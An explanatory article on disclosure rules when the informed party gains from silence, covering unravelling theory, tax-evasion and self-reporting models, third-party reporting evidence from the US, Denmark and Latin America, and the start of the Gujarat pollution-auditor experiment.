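# Disclosure rules when the only informed party gains from silence: tax, emissions, food labels and AI-generated content

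## Why the party that knows may stay silent

A disclosure rule requires a person or firm to state a fact that other people want to know. The informed party is the person or firm that knows the fact. Often no one else knows it, and the informed party loses by stating it. For example, someone selling a used car knows that the gearbox slips on cold mornings. A buyer who test-drives the car on a warm afternoon won't notice this, and the seller will probably get a better price by not mentioning it.

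Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. A tax office wants to know how much cash a plumber took in last year, an environmental regulator wants to know what a factory emits at night, and shoppers want to know how much fat is in a salad dressing. More recently, lawmakers in several places have decided that people should know when a text, image or recording comes from an AI system. Many disclosure rules work by self-reporting, which requires the informed party to state the fact itself. Self-reporting is cheap because nobody else has to look for the fact, but the state has to rely on the word of someone who gains from silence or a false answer.

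*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces federal disclosure law in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Congress later extended it to company accounts (1934), loan terms (1968), toxic releases from industrial plants (1986) and the nutrients in food (1990). These laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread thinly over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers who have a strong reason to lobby against them. It is also not obvious that the laws are needed, since economists have a well-known argument that a seller cannot hide bad news for long even without them.

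### Why hiding should fail

Suppose many sellers each offer one item, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers will pay one pound for each point of quality they expect. Each seller knows the quality of their own item, but buyers know only the spread. Sellers can state the quality for free or stay silent, but they may not lie.

If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average, 50 pounds. A seller whose item rates 90 can get 40 pounds more by disclosing its quality, and every seller above 50 gains something by doing the same. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and pay them 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then do better to disclose. The price paid to silent sellers falls to 12.50, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only sellers with a quality below 1 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers end up taking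 silence as a sign of the worst possible quality, so sellers can't hide poor quality by staying silent.

Two papers from 1981 set out the argument in general form. Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples as its example. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller puts no number on the box, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so a vague but true statement earns the seller no more than an exact one.

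This is not very surprising when many sellers compete, but Grossman argued that it also holds for a monopolist with a new product, whose customers have never bought from the firm before and never will again. Those customers don't need a track record, because they can consider what kind of seller would gain from saying so little.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Because he can always report everything, he withholds data only if the buyer's estimate of quality will be at least as high as it would be with all the facts. A buyer who understands this strategy is right on average, so if the estimate were too high for some products, it would have to be too low for others. The salesman would have done better to report everything about those others, so the estimate is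 never too high. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that any missing data is unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to report everything.

Grossman concluded from this that where disclosure costs nothing, a law compelling sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. He thought compelling disclosure could even do harm, because a seller who fears a lawsuit over some undisclosed "material" fact may give the buyer so many documents that the facts that matter are hard to find. He also warned that the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly, and he asked readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution."

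### What the argument needs

The caution was justified, because unravelling rests on several conditions and many real markets fail at least one of them.

Buyers must be able to verify the claim, at least after the sale. A diamond seller can state a weight and take the stone back if an independent scale shows a different one. In Grossman's example, a doctor can say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check it. If claims cannot be checked, sellers of good items cannot distinguish themselves, every item sells for the same price, and owners of good items may withdraw from the market. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. Grossman's remedy is a warranty, which pays out on something both sides can observe, such as a breakdown. A seller who knows that the car is sound can offer one cheaply, and buyers can treat a missing warranty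 as a bad sign.

For the unravelling to be complete, disclosure must also cost next to nothing. Suppose the same sellers must each pay 10 pounds to prove an item's quality, for instance by hiring a laboratory. A seller whose item is worth 20 pounds keeps 10 after paying for proof. If everyone with an item worth less than 20 stays silent, buyers will also pay 10 for an uncertified item, so none of those sellers gains by paying for proof. The unravelling stops there, and buyers who see no certificate cannot tell whether an item is worthless or just not good enough to justify the laboratory's fee.

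Hotz and Xiao show that competing firms may stay silent even when disclosure is free, whether their products are good or bad. If buyers have varied tastes, better information can make them more willing to switch brands, which pushes down every firm's prices. Each firm may therefore prefer that customers not fully understand how the products differ.

A seller may also leave facts out because buyers have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer is not fooled on average, but does not learn the other facts. Milgrom (2008) later gave an everyday example in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, in which a furnace salesman brings out a chart of lifetime costs that favours one model, and the customer has to wonder which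 other charts exist.

Finally, unravelling requires the audience to notice that information is missing, know that the other party has it, and assume the worst. Shoppers in a hurry may do none of this. Dranove and Jin surveyed studies of health care, schools and finance, and report that unravelling often does not occur in practice. The laboratory and market tests described in the section on nutrition labels offer evidence on how much of this is due to the audience.

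### Silence that nobody can hold against you

Even a perfectly shrewd audience may not be able to tell what silence means. Milgrom pointed out that his proof assumes the buyer can check both the product facts and a statement like "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can't check such a statement, silence may just mean that the seller had nothing to report. This problem matters for nearly every rule described in later sections.

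Company managers sometimes keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that they do so because investors cannot be sure that they have the information. *Certification Design with Common Values* gives the same result for product markets, where sellers of poor goods conceal what they know and pass for sellers who know nothing.

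The numbers from the first example show how much this protects informed sellers of low-quality items. Suppose disclosure is free and, out of every 100 sellers, 25 have never had their item tested and cannot prove that they haven't, while the other 75 know its quality exactly. The 25 informed sellers whose items rate below 33 can then safely stay silent. Their items average about 17 and the untested items average 50, so buyers correctly value the silent group at its average of 33. A seller whose item rates 10 therefore gets 33 for it. Informed sellers above 33 still disclose.

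As uninformed sellers become rarer, fewer informed sellers can hide by staying silent, but the number falls slowly. If u is the share of sellers who have nothing to report, the cut-off in this example is 100 × √u / (1 + √u). Informed sellers below 24 can hide when u is 10 per cent, and those below 9 can still hide when u is 1 per cent. A few sellers who truthfully don't know can therefore give cover to a much larger number who do.

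Even a seller who is usually well informed can hide a bad result if a particular test can fail. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller runs a test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one, so the buyer has to allow for the possibility that the test did not work. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt", which buyers give to honest and dishonest sellers alike because they cannot tell them apart.

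Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to investors who may learn bad news from other sources. When they do, managers who had kept quiet disclose what they know if it is less bad than investors now fear. In the example above, suppose buyers learn from another source that an item rates below 33. The price a silent seller can get drops to 17 at most, so a seller whose item rates 30 now gains by disclosing the rating. Doing so also reveals that the seller had the information all along.

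### The price of a false return

Unravelling works because buyers respond to silence by paying less, but a tax office has no price to cut. It also has the problem Dye described, because it cannot tell whether a filer has anything to disclose. Most people who leave the cash income line blank had none, so a blank line does not show that a plumber is hiding income. Unravelling further assumes that nobody lies, but a filer can enter a false figure. The state therefore has to make hiding income worse for the filer, on average, than reporting it.

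In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972) the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo treated it as just that, a bet. Suppose a filer owes a tax T on income that nobody else has reported. A filer who leaves it out saves T if the tax office never notices. If the office does notice, the filer pays T after all plus a penalty of f times T. Call the chance of being caught p; this is the detection probability. For someone who cares only about the average outcome (economists say risk-neutral), the expected gain from hiding is

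(1 − p) × T − p × f × T = T × [1 − p(1 + f)].

Hiding therefore pays unless p is at least 1/(1 + f).

US law sets a penalty of 20 per cent for a negligent or substantial understatement of tax. For that penalty alone to deter a filer, p, the chance that the tax office catches a hidden item, has to reach 1/1.2, or 83 per cent. At the 75 per cent rate for civil fraud, p has to reach 57 per cent. If the office catches one hidden item in twenty, a filer who hides 1,000 in tax gains 940 on average at the lower rate and about 912 at the higher one. The penalty alone would deter that filer only if it were nineteen times the tax.

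The amount T drops out of the condition, so a small omission and a large one are equally good bets if the chance of discovery is the same, though a tax office may well look harder for large ones. The chance that the office finds this income, p, can be far lower than the chance of an audit. If the office audits one return in twenty and its auditors find hidden cash half the time, p is 2.5 per cent.

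Most people are not risk-neutral, and those who dislike risk will hide less. But in Allingham and Sandmo's model, even a cautious filer hides something whenever the bet is favourable, because the risk on the first few pounds is trivial. The model leaves out conscience and the fear of scandal, which surely keep some people honest even when evasion would pay. It measures only how much the rule itself deters evasion, which is very little where p is a few per cent and f is below one.

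### A lower fine for those who come forward

A high detection rate is expensive, and part of the expense is wasted on finding out what offenders could have told the inspector. To get offenders to report themselves, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose charging those who do so an amount equal to, or just under, what they could expect to pay on average if they kept quiet.

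Suppose the fine for an illegal discharge is 1,000 and inspectors catch one offender in ten. An offender who stays silent then pays 100 on average. If the authority charges 99 to anyone who comes forward, an offender who compares the two amounts will report. Deterrence hardly changes, because a firm deciding whether to discharge weighs the benefit against a cost of 99 instead of 100.

Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections needed. If 200 of 1,000 factories discharge illegally and there is no self-reporting, inspectors who visit 100 factories catch 20 offenders and collect 20,000 in fines. With self-reporting, the 200 offenders report and pay 99 each, or 19,800 in total, and inspectors need to visit only a tenth of the remaining 800 factories, or 80. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain 99 instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying 1,000. An early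 report may also allow someone to contain a toxic spill before it spreads.

The scheme works only if inspectors keep visiting the factories that reported nothing and any that lied still face the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of the US law on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or prison on top of any penalty for the release itself. If the visits stopped, factories would expect no penalty for silence and would stop reporting.

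Self-reporting does not always reduce enforcement costs. A police officer at the roadside watches every passing driver, so one driver's confession to speeding does not let the force withdraw the officer. Self-reporting also adds processing costs, because the authority has to process every offender rather than only those it catches. At a detection rate of one in ten, an inspection has to cost more than nine times as much as processing a report before the scheme saves money. The case for confession is strongest when the authority knows that something happened but not who did it, because one confession then ends the search. A confession should therefore earn a large reduction in the penalty when the police have no evidence and a small one when they are close to catching the offender.

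Real discounts for admitting an offence seem too small. Kaplow and Shavell observed that they are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one. In the example, an authority that halved the fine to 500 would think it was being generous, but no offender who did the sum would come forward, because the expected fine for staying silent is only 100. Some people also misjudge the odds of being caught, or do not know that they have broken a rule. Others know that their own case is unusually hard to detect. A factory with a 2 per cent chance of discovery expects to pay 20 if it stays silent, so it will not come forward to pay 99.

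The principle is more limited for tax. Suppose an evader owes 1,000, the penalty is 20 per cent and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. Staying silent means a 10 per cent chance of paying 1,200, or 120 on average, so the evader would confess only if the state settled the debt for 120 or less. Honest filers, who paid in full, would soon learn to hide what they owe and confess afterwards. Rewarding confession makes existing deterrence cheaper to maintain, but it cannot make up for missing deterrence.

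### What a rule can change

A government that wants the fact anyway has six levers, and most working disclosure rules use more than one.

A regulator can raise the detection probability, the weak term in the formula, by inspecting more often or by directly measuring what people are supposed to disclose. But every visit costs money, including visits to people who told the truth.

A government can raise the penalty for staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell repeat the economist Gary Becker's argument that the cheapest policy is a very high fine with few inspections, because fines cost society little to impose and inspections cost a lot. But a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and judges may be unwilling to ruin someone over a small omission.

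It can reward confession, on the terms above.

A regulator can find a second informed party. An employer knows what it paid its staff, and if it reports those wages separately, the tax office is almost sure to catch a worker who leaves them out, without sending anyone to check. This works only where a second person knows the fact and does not share in the gain from hiding it.

A disclosure rule can change who pays the verifier. Many rules require an outside auditor or certifier, and often the inspected firm chooses and pays that auditor. Dranove and Jin ask whether certifiers in that position report truthfully, and they point to stock analysts who work for the brokerages selling the shares. A verifier who depends on the informed party's money may have the same reason to keep quiet.

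A regulator can also require records. This measure addresses Dye's problem most directly, because if a firm must log every test or delivery, an inspector can check its claim that it had nothing to report. Records also help when testing a product would not reveal the relevant fact, such as how a farmer grew a crop. However, the informed party usually writes the records. A false ledger is hard to detect on its own, but much easier when a supplier or customer has its own record of the same transaction.

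## Tax: income that others report and income that only the earner reports

Income tax shows how much a second informed party matters, because the same authority taxes wages and business profits under the same penalties. The main difference is whether anyone besides the earner reports the income to the authority.

### How the tax authority learns of income

Two plumbers in the United States each earn $60,000 a year. One works for a building company, which deducts income tax from each paycheck and sends it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. After the year ends, the company files a Form W-2 listing the year's wages and the tax withheld, and gives the plumber a copy. The plumber then files a return that should show the same amounts, and IRS computers compare the two. If the return lists wages of only $50,000, the IRS writes to the plumber to propose more tax.

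The other plumber is a sole trader (a "sole proprietor" in US law), someone who runs a business without forming a company. This plumber collects money from customers, pays for the van and the copper pipe, and reports the profit. Nobody withholds tax, so the plumber pays it in four instalments a year. Business customers must report payments above a set amount, and card processors report the plumber's card takings. But householders don't have to report what they pay, and nobody else reports the plumber's costs. If the plumber reports a profit of $35,000, the IRS has no second figure to compare it with. To check it, an examiner would have to go through books that the plumber kept.

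### How much goes missing

The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023) gives the rates at which people misreport income. The rate is 1 per cent when the payer both reports the amount and withholds tax, which in practice means wages. It is 6 per cent when the payer reports but does not withhold, as with dividends and pensions, and 55 per cent when there is little or no third-party reporting, as with the profits of sole traders.

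The last figure, 55 per cent, is the share of sole traders' profit that goes unreported, not the share of sole traders who cheat or the share of takings they hide. The IRS adds up the income that people left out, subtracts any that they overstated, and divides the result by the income they should have reported. Suppose the plumber takes in $100,000 and spends $60,000, so that the true profit is $40,000. If the plumber leaves out $10,000 of takings and invents $12,000 of costs, the return will show a profit of $18,000. The plumber has hidden only a tenth of the takings, but 55 per cent of the profit.

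The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts it at $696 billion, of which $179 billion, or 26 per cent, comes from income with little or no third-party reporting. Sole traders outside farming account for $117 billion of that, and landlords and owners of royalties for another $28 billion. Wages, by far the largest kind of income in the country, account for $9 billion of the gap. The $179 billion covers only income tax. The IRS projects a further loss of $71 billion in the social security contributions that self-employed people pay for themselves.

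The difference between 1 and 6 per cent is not due to withholding alone, because the two rates apply to different kinds of income. Of the $22 billion lost on income that payers report without withholding, about $19 billion comes from pensions and social security benefits. Only part of such a payment may be taxable, and the retiree has to work out how much, so the return can be wrong even when the payer's report is accurate. Interest and dividends, where the reported amount is usually the taxable amount, account for only about $3 billion.

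### How good the estimates are

The rates come from audits of randomly sampled returns for the tax years 2014 to 2016, so they are not distorted by the IRS's practice of auditing people it already suspects. But an examiner going through a sole trader's books will miss cash that was never recorded in them. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) describes a statistical adjustment for this, called detection controlled estimation. Roughly, if some examiners find much more hidden income than others on similar returns, the method treats the difference as income that the others missed.

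The 55 per cent therefore depends partly on a model. It may also err in the other direction, because the IRS assumes that its examiners never overstate what a person owes, although some of their findings are reduced on appeal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pressed the IRS on the adjustment. GAO records that the IRS said in July 2025 it was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate what audits miss. Even a large correction would not change the ranking of the three rates. If half of the 55 per cent were an artefact of the model, the rate for sole traders would still be more than 25 times the rate for wages.

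The dollar figures for 2022 are weaker evidence, because the IRS did not audit a sample of 2022 returns to get them. It scaled the tax lost on each kind of income in 2014 to 2016 in line with how much of that income people reported. This assumes that behaviour had not changed, so the method would hide any change. Suppose sole traders earn $100, report $45 and hide $55. If they later hide $60 and report only $40, the method scales the $55 down to about $49, so evasion appears to fall when it has risen.

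The IRS warns in its projections that they do not predict how people behave. In a less careful press release announcing the 2022 figures, the IRS (2024) said that the share of tax paid voluntarily and on time had held steady at 85 per cent, and that the gap had grown with the economy and not because taxpayers had changed their behaviour. But the method would have produced a nearly steady share whatever taxpayers had done.

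No newer estimate has appeared. The IRS was due to publish projections for 2023 in the autumn of 2025. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that the IRS still lists them as delayed. Barry Johnson ran the agency's data office when it produced the 2022 figures. He reports that the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". Johnson thinks such a review may be justified but sees no reason for it to hold up the scheduled figures. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, suspects that the administration would rather not draw attention to falling collections after it cut the agency's staff, though Bell also notes that figures for 2023 could not show the effect of those cuts. In mid-November 2026 the economist Paul Krugman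 was still citing the 2022 projection as the last official one, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. (The $606 billion is what remains of the $696 billion after late payments and enforcement.)

GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. This estimate does not update the tax gap, which also includes honest mistakes and tax that people report but pay late.

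### Whether sole traders are simply different people

The IRS rates cover different people as well as different kinds of income. Someone who dislikes rules or enjoys taking risks may be more likely to start a business, and might hide income in any job that allowed it. If that explains most of the 55 per cent, more third-party reporting would reduce misreporting by less than the rates suggest.

An experiment in Denmark provides the best evidence on this. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, including both employees and the self-employed. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Danish employers, banks and pension funds tell the authority what they have paid each person, and it sends that person a return with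 those amounts filled in. The filer has to add anything that nobody else has reported.

Auditors in Denmark found that filers understated their income by about 0.3 per cent where others reported it, and by about 40 per cent where only the filer did. Third parties report about 95 per cent of all income there, so filers hid only about 2 per cent overall.

These rates answer the objection better than the American ones because the researchers could compare both kinds of income on the same person's return. Filers with a lot of self-reported income hid a good deal of it but were almost perfectly accurate about the income that someone else had reported. A dishonest person would presumably have misreported both. Personal traits such as age, sex, marital status and church membership also explained very little of who evaded, compared with whether a person had any income that nobody else reported.

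The following year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both the audited and unaudited halves of the sample. Some letters said that the authority would certainly audit the recipient's next return, and others said that it would audit half of the people who received that letter. A comparison group received no letter. The threat of an audit increased self-reported income, and the certain threat had a larger effect than the 50 percent chance. People audited the year before also reported more of this income. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits affected third-party-reported income, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

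This also explains why countries that audit only a few returns in a hundred have far less evasion than the deterrence formula from the previous section seems to predict. For someone on a salary, the probability of detection is close to one, far above the audit rate. Some economists had instead concluded that people must be paying out of conscience or civic duty. For the part of income where the probability of detection really is low, Danes behaved much as the formula suggests. The Danish study also used jumps in the tax schedule to test the effect of tax rates, and found that higher rates lead people to hide slightly more.

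The authority sent the study's letters only to employees, so they provide no direct evidence on how the self-employed respond to a threatened audit. The researchers assigned audits and letters at random, but could not assign employers at random. Pre-filled returns may also have raised compliance, since it is easiest to leave the numbers as they are. Danish auditors could not find everything, and the study did not scale up what they found in the way the IRS does. The Danish 40 per cent is therefore probably too low and is not directly comparable with the American 55.

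### Why employers do not help their staff to cheat

Employers have an opportunity to file false reports. Suppose a company pays a worker $1,000 in cash and leaves it off the W-2. At a 22 per cent income tax rate, the worker saves $220, and the two together save about $153 in Social Security and Medicare contributions. They could split the total of about $373.

A company deducts wages from its taxable profit. If it does not declare the $1,000 as wages, it cannot deduct it and pays $210 more tax at the US corporate rate of 21 per cent, which reduces the gain to $163. To keep the full gain, the company also has to hide $1,000 of its sales. But even $163 is worth having, and a company that already hides sales would have cash to pay staff with.

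If a company and its workers could collude without friction, they would agree on the false figure that suited them best, and third-party reporting would achieve nothing. In *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) explain why this rarely happens in large firms. A firm with many employees and complicated work needs accurate records to run the business, so even if it kept a false set for the tax office, it would still need the true set for itself. Many people in the firm therefore know, or can find out, what it really pays, and any one of them can reveal the fraud, deliberately or by accident. For example, a bookkeeper may fall out with the owner, or a worker applying for a mortgage may show the bank a true payslip.

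The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of employees. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance in any year of exposing the scheme, independently of the others, and exposure always leads to a penalty, the chance that at least one of n employees exposes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 5 per cent for a firm with five staff, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. As calculated in the previous section, a 20 per cent penalty deters a risk-neutral evader only if the detection probability is at least 83 per cent. On these assumptions, a firm reaches that level at 179 employees, even if the tax office never audits anybody. With the 75 per cent penalty for fraud, 85 employees are enough.

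This explains why a low audit rate and modest penalties can support a large income tax in a country of large firms. As Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2012) observed in an earlier policy brief, all advanced economies collect most of their tax through third parties such as employers, banks and pension funds. It also suggests that the system should be weak in small firms. A family restaurant with four staff has few people who might reveal evasion, and some of them are related to the owner. In the wider model of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, the number of employees per firm rises as a country develops, and so does the share of income that the state can tax.

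Evidence from Mexico fits this account. *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance* (Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías, 2020) compares the wages that firms reported to the social security agency with those that workers gave in household surveys. Firms under-reported wages substantially, though large firms did so less than small ones. In 1997 Mexico tied workers' pensions more closely to the wages their employers reported. Under-reporting then fell more for younger workers, who had more to gain from the new rules. Workers will go along with a false report as long as it costs them nothing, so employers report most reliably when workers want the true figure on record. A later section considers whether a company that provides an AI system could act as a similar reporter for its users.

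### Concealment moves to the other side of the account

If a tax authority gets a second report on one line of a return, the filer can still change the other lines. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied this in Ecuador, where the tax authority compared companies' returns with information from other sources and wrote to those that seemed to have underreported revenue in past years. Many filed corrected returns with higher revenue. When the letter gave the figure that the authority had calculated, companies raised their reported revenue only to that amount.

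For every extra dollar of revenue they reported, companies also reported 96 cents of extra costs. At a corporate tax rate of 25 per cent, a company that reports $100 of previously hidden sales owes $25 more tax, but only $1 more if it also claims $96 of extra costs.

Some of these costs may have been real. A company that hides a sale may also leave out what it paid for the goods, since a large purchase with no matching sale would look odd. But it is hard to believe that genuine costs would come so close to cancelling the new revenue, and the authority had no easy way to check them. The letters were cheap to send and led companies to report their revenue more accurately, but they raised very little tax.

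Small businesses in the United States reacted in a similar way when card companies began to report on them. Since 2011, firms that process card payments have had to send the IRS a Form 1099-K showing each merchant's total card takings for the year, but not cash takings. In *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?*, Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) identified the sole traders most likely to have been hiding sales as those who reported total receipts equal to, or only slightly above, the amount on the form. A shop that takes cards almost certainly takes some cash too, so a total that matches the card figure suggests that the owner reported only what the IRS could see.

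In this group the new form raised reported receipts by up to 24 per cent. The traders also reported higher expenses, which nobody else reports, and these offset most of the increase. Suppose a trader who once reported receipts of $100,000 and expenses of $60,000 now reports $124,000 and $80,000. The reported profit on which the trader is taxed would rise by only $4,000.

Third-party reporting can still work despite these two results. Wages are hard to hide partly because employees have few costs to deduct, so a report of gross pay nearly determines the tax they owe. A business pays tax on its revenue minus its costs. Until someone else reports both, the owner can correct one figure and misstate the other to make up the difference.

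### Customers as witnesses

Under a value added tax, sales between businesses are reported twice, once as the seller's sales and once as the buyer's costs. Each business pays tax on what it sells and claims back the tax on what it buys, so the buyer wants a receipt for the amount that the seller would like to leave out. The chain of receipts ends with the shopper, who cannot claim anything back. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested how much the receipts matter by having the Chilean tax authority send warning letters to randomly chosen firms. The letters increased tax payments mainly on sales to final consumers. They had much less effect on sales between firms, which already left a paper trail.

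The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to fix this last link by paying shoppers to ask for receipts. Under its Nota Fiscal Paulista programme, which began in 2007, customers who gave the shop their tax number and asked for a receipt got back a share of the tax the shop paid, along with tickets for a regular lottery. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not.

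Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, compared retailers, which sell to the public, with wholesalers, which mostly do not. Over four years the rewards programme raised the sales that retailers reported by at least 21 per cent. Retailers also reported higher costs, as in Ecuador and the United States, but these only partly offset the increase in reported sales. Tax revenue, net of the rewards, rose by 9.3 per cent.

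Because the reward on a typical purchase was small, a shop could in principle get round the programme by offering a discount to customers who went without a receipt. But the owner would have to make this offer to hundreds of strangers, any of whom might take the discount and then complain. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez describe the same difficulty inside a large firm, and Naritomi found that the programme had a larger effect on shops with many customers. A builder who has ten clients a year and can offer each a large discount for cash would be much harder to reach this way. The programme also gives the state a record of what individuals buy, which some people would think the revenue doesn't justify.

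### The politics of reporting duties

Third-party reporting does not change what anyone owes. Economists who study tax compliance generally favor it, but it is unpopular with the people it covers. In 2025 the United States withdrew or narrowed several of these reporting requirements.

Before the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, payment platforms and online marketplaces, such as PayPal and eBay, had to send the IRS a Form 1099-K only for sellers who received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions a year. Section 9674 of the act lowered the threshold to $600, with no minimum number of transactions, starting with payments made in 2022. The IRS postponed the change at the end of 2022 and again at the end of 2023. In late 2024 it announced thresholds of $5,000 for 2024, $2,500 for 2025 and $600 from 2026. Section 70432 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Public Law 119-21), signed on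 4 July 2025, retroactively restored the old threshold, so the $600 rule never took effect. Card processors still have to report payments from the first dollar.

The threshold for reporting a business's payments to a contractor had been $600 a year since 1954. Section 70433 of the same act raises it to $2,000 for payments made from 2026, and adjusts it for inflation after that. From 2026, a landlord who pays a self-employed plumber $1,500 over the year no longer has to tell the IRS.

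The opponents of the $600 rule had a reasonable case. A platform reports what a seller received, but the seller owes tax only on a gain. Someone who bought a sofa for $1,500 and sold it for $700 would have owed nothing, but would have received a tax form and might have had to explain the sale to the IRS. Millions of people would have been in that position, and few of them had been hiding anything. But a $20,000 threshold leaves out many people who earn a real second income online, and the IRS again relies entirely on them to report it. A threshold between the two would have spared most people like the sofa seller, and the IRS was gradually lowering the threshold through that range when Congress ended its plan.

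The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 extended stockbrokers' reporting duties to businesses that carry out transfers of digital assets for customers. The Treasury issued two sets of rules to implement this. The mid-2024 rules require exchanges and other firms that hold customers' assets to report sales made from 2025 onwards. A rule of December 2024 would have extended the duty, from 2027, to some decentralised finance services. These services provide software that lets people trade directly with one another, and they never hold the assets. Congress overturned the December rule through a joint resolution (H.J. Res. 25, now Public Law 119-5), which the president signed on 10 April 2025. It did so under the Congressional Review Act, which bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. The rules for exchanges remain in force.

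Supporters of this repeal argued that such services often do not know who their users are. If that is right, they are not a second informed party in the way that an employer is, or an exchange, which already holds its customers' names and trading records. The rule would have required the services to start collecting names and tax numbers to report, and users who wanted to stay unknown could have moved to software that nobody in the United States controls. The Treasury answered that the services that run trading websites do deal with customers and could ask them for this information.

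The platforms, too, already knew whom they paid and how much, which is what the $600 rule would have made them report. The form would have cost them little beyond printing and checking tax numbers. It will be some time before anyone can measure what the IRS lost by the repeal, because its published rates come from audits of returns for 2016 and earlier, and the overdue projections are for 2023.

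## Pollution audits in Gujarat: when the polluter pays the auditor

An employer can report its workers' wages reliably because it already keeps the figures and gains little from misstating them. No outsider has similar knowledge of a factory's smoke and waste water. A government can try to fill this gap by requiring the factory to hire an auditor, who measures the emissions and reports them to the regulator. Many countries do this, and company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets rely on similar audits. In nearly all these markets, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when firms lose that choice.

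### The audits that a court ordered

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), which had about 20,000 plants to watch. 3ie is a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, including this audit programme.

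An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air from the boiler chimney and the water from the final outlet, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

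None of these safeguards changed how an auditor won business. The three-year limit does little when the next plant also wants a lenient auditor, because a reputation for leniency helps the auditor win that job too. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have been taking all the readings they reported, and an auditor who did take them all would have had to charge far more than the going rate.

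The board thought the audit reports too unreliable to use in enforcement and gave them only a formal review. A group of dye manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board did nothing with them. The court dismissed the petition in 2010 and, as CAIN India reports, told the board to use the data instead of leaving it in its archives.

### The experiment

The researchers and the GPCB randomly divided 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into two groups. Audits continued as before at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things about the 2009 and 2010 audits.

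The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges, which do not audit plants of this class, then made backchecks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which readings the colleges would choose. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

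Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the board. The backchecks let them compare the plant's own auditor's measurement of a chimney with a measurement by someone who had nothing to gain from the result. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 of the 473 plants.

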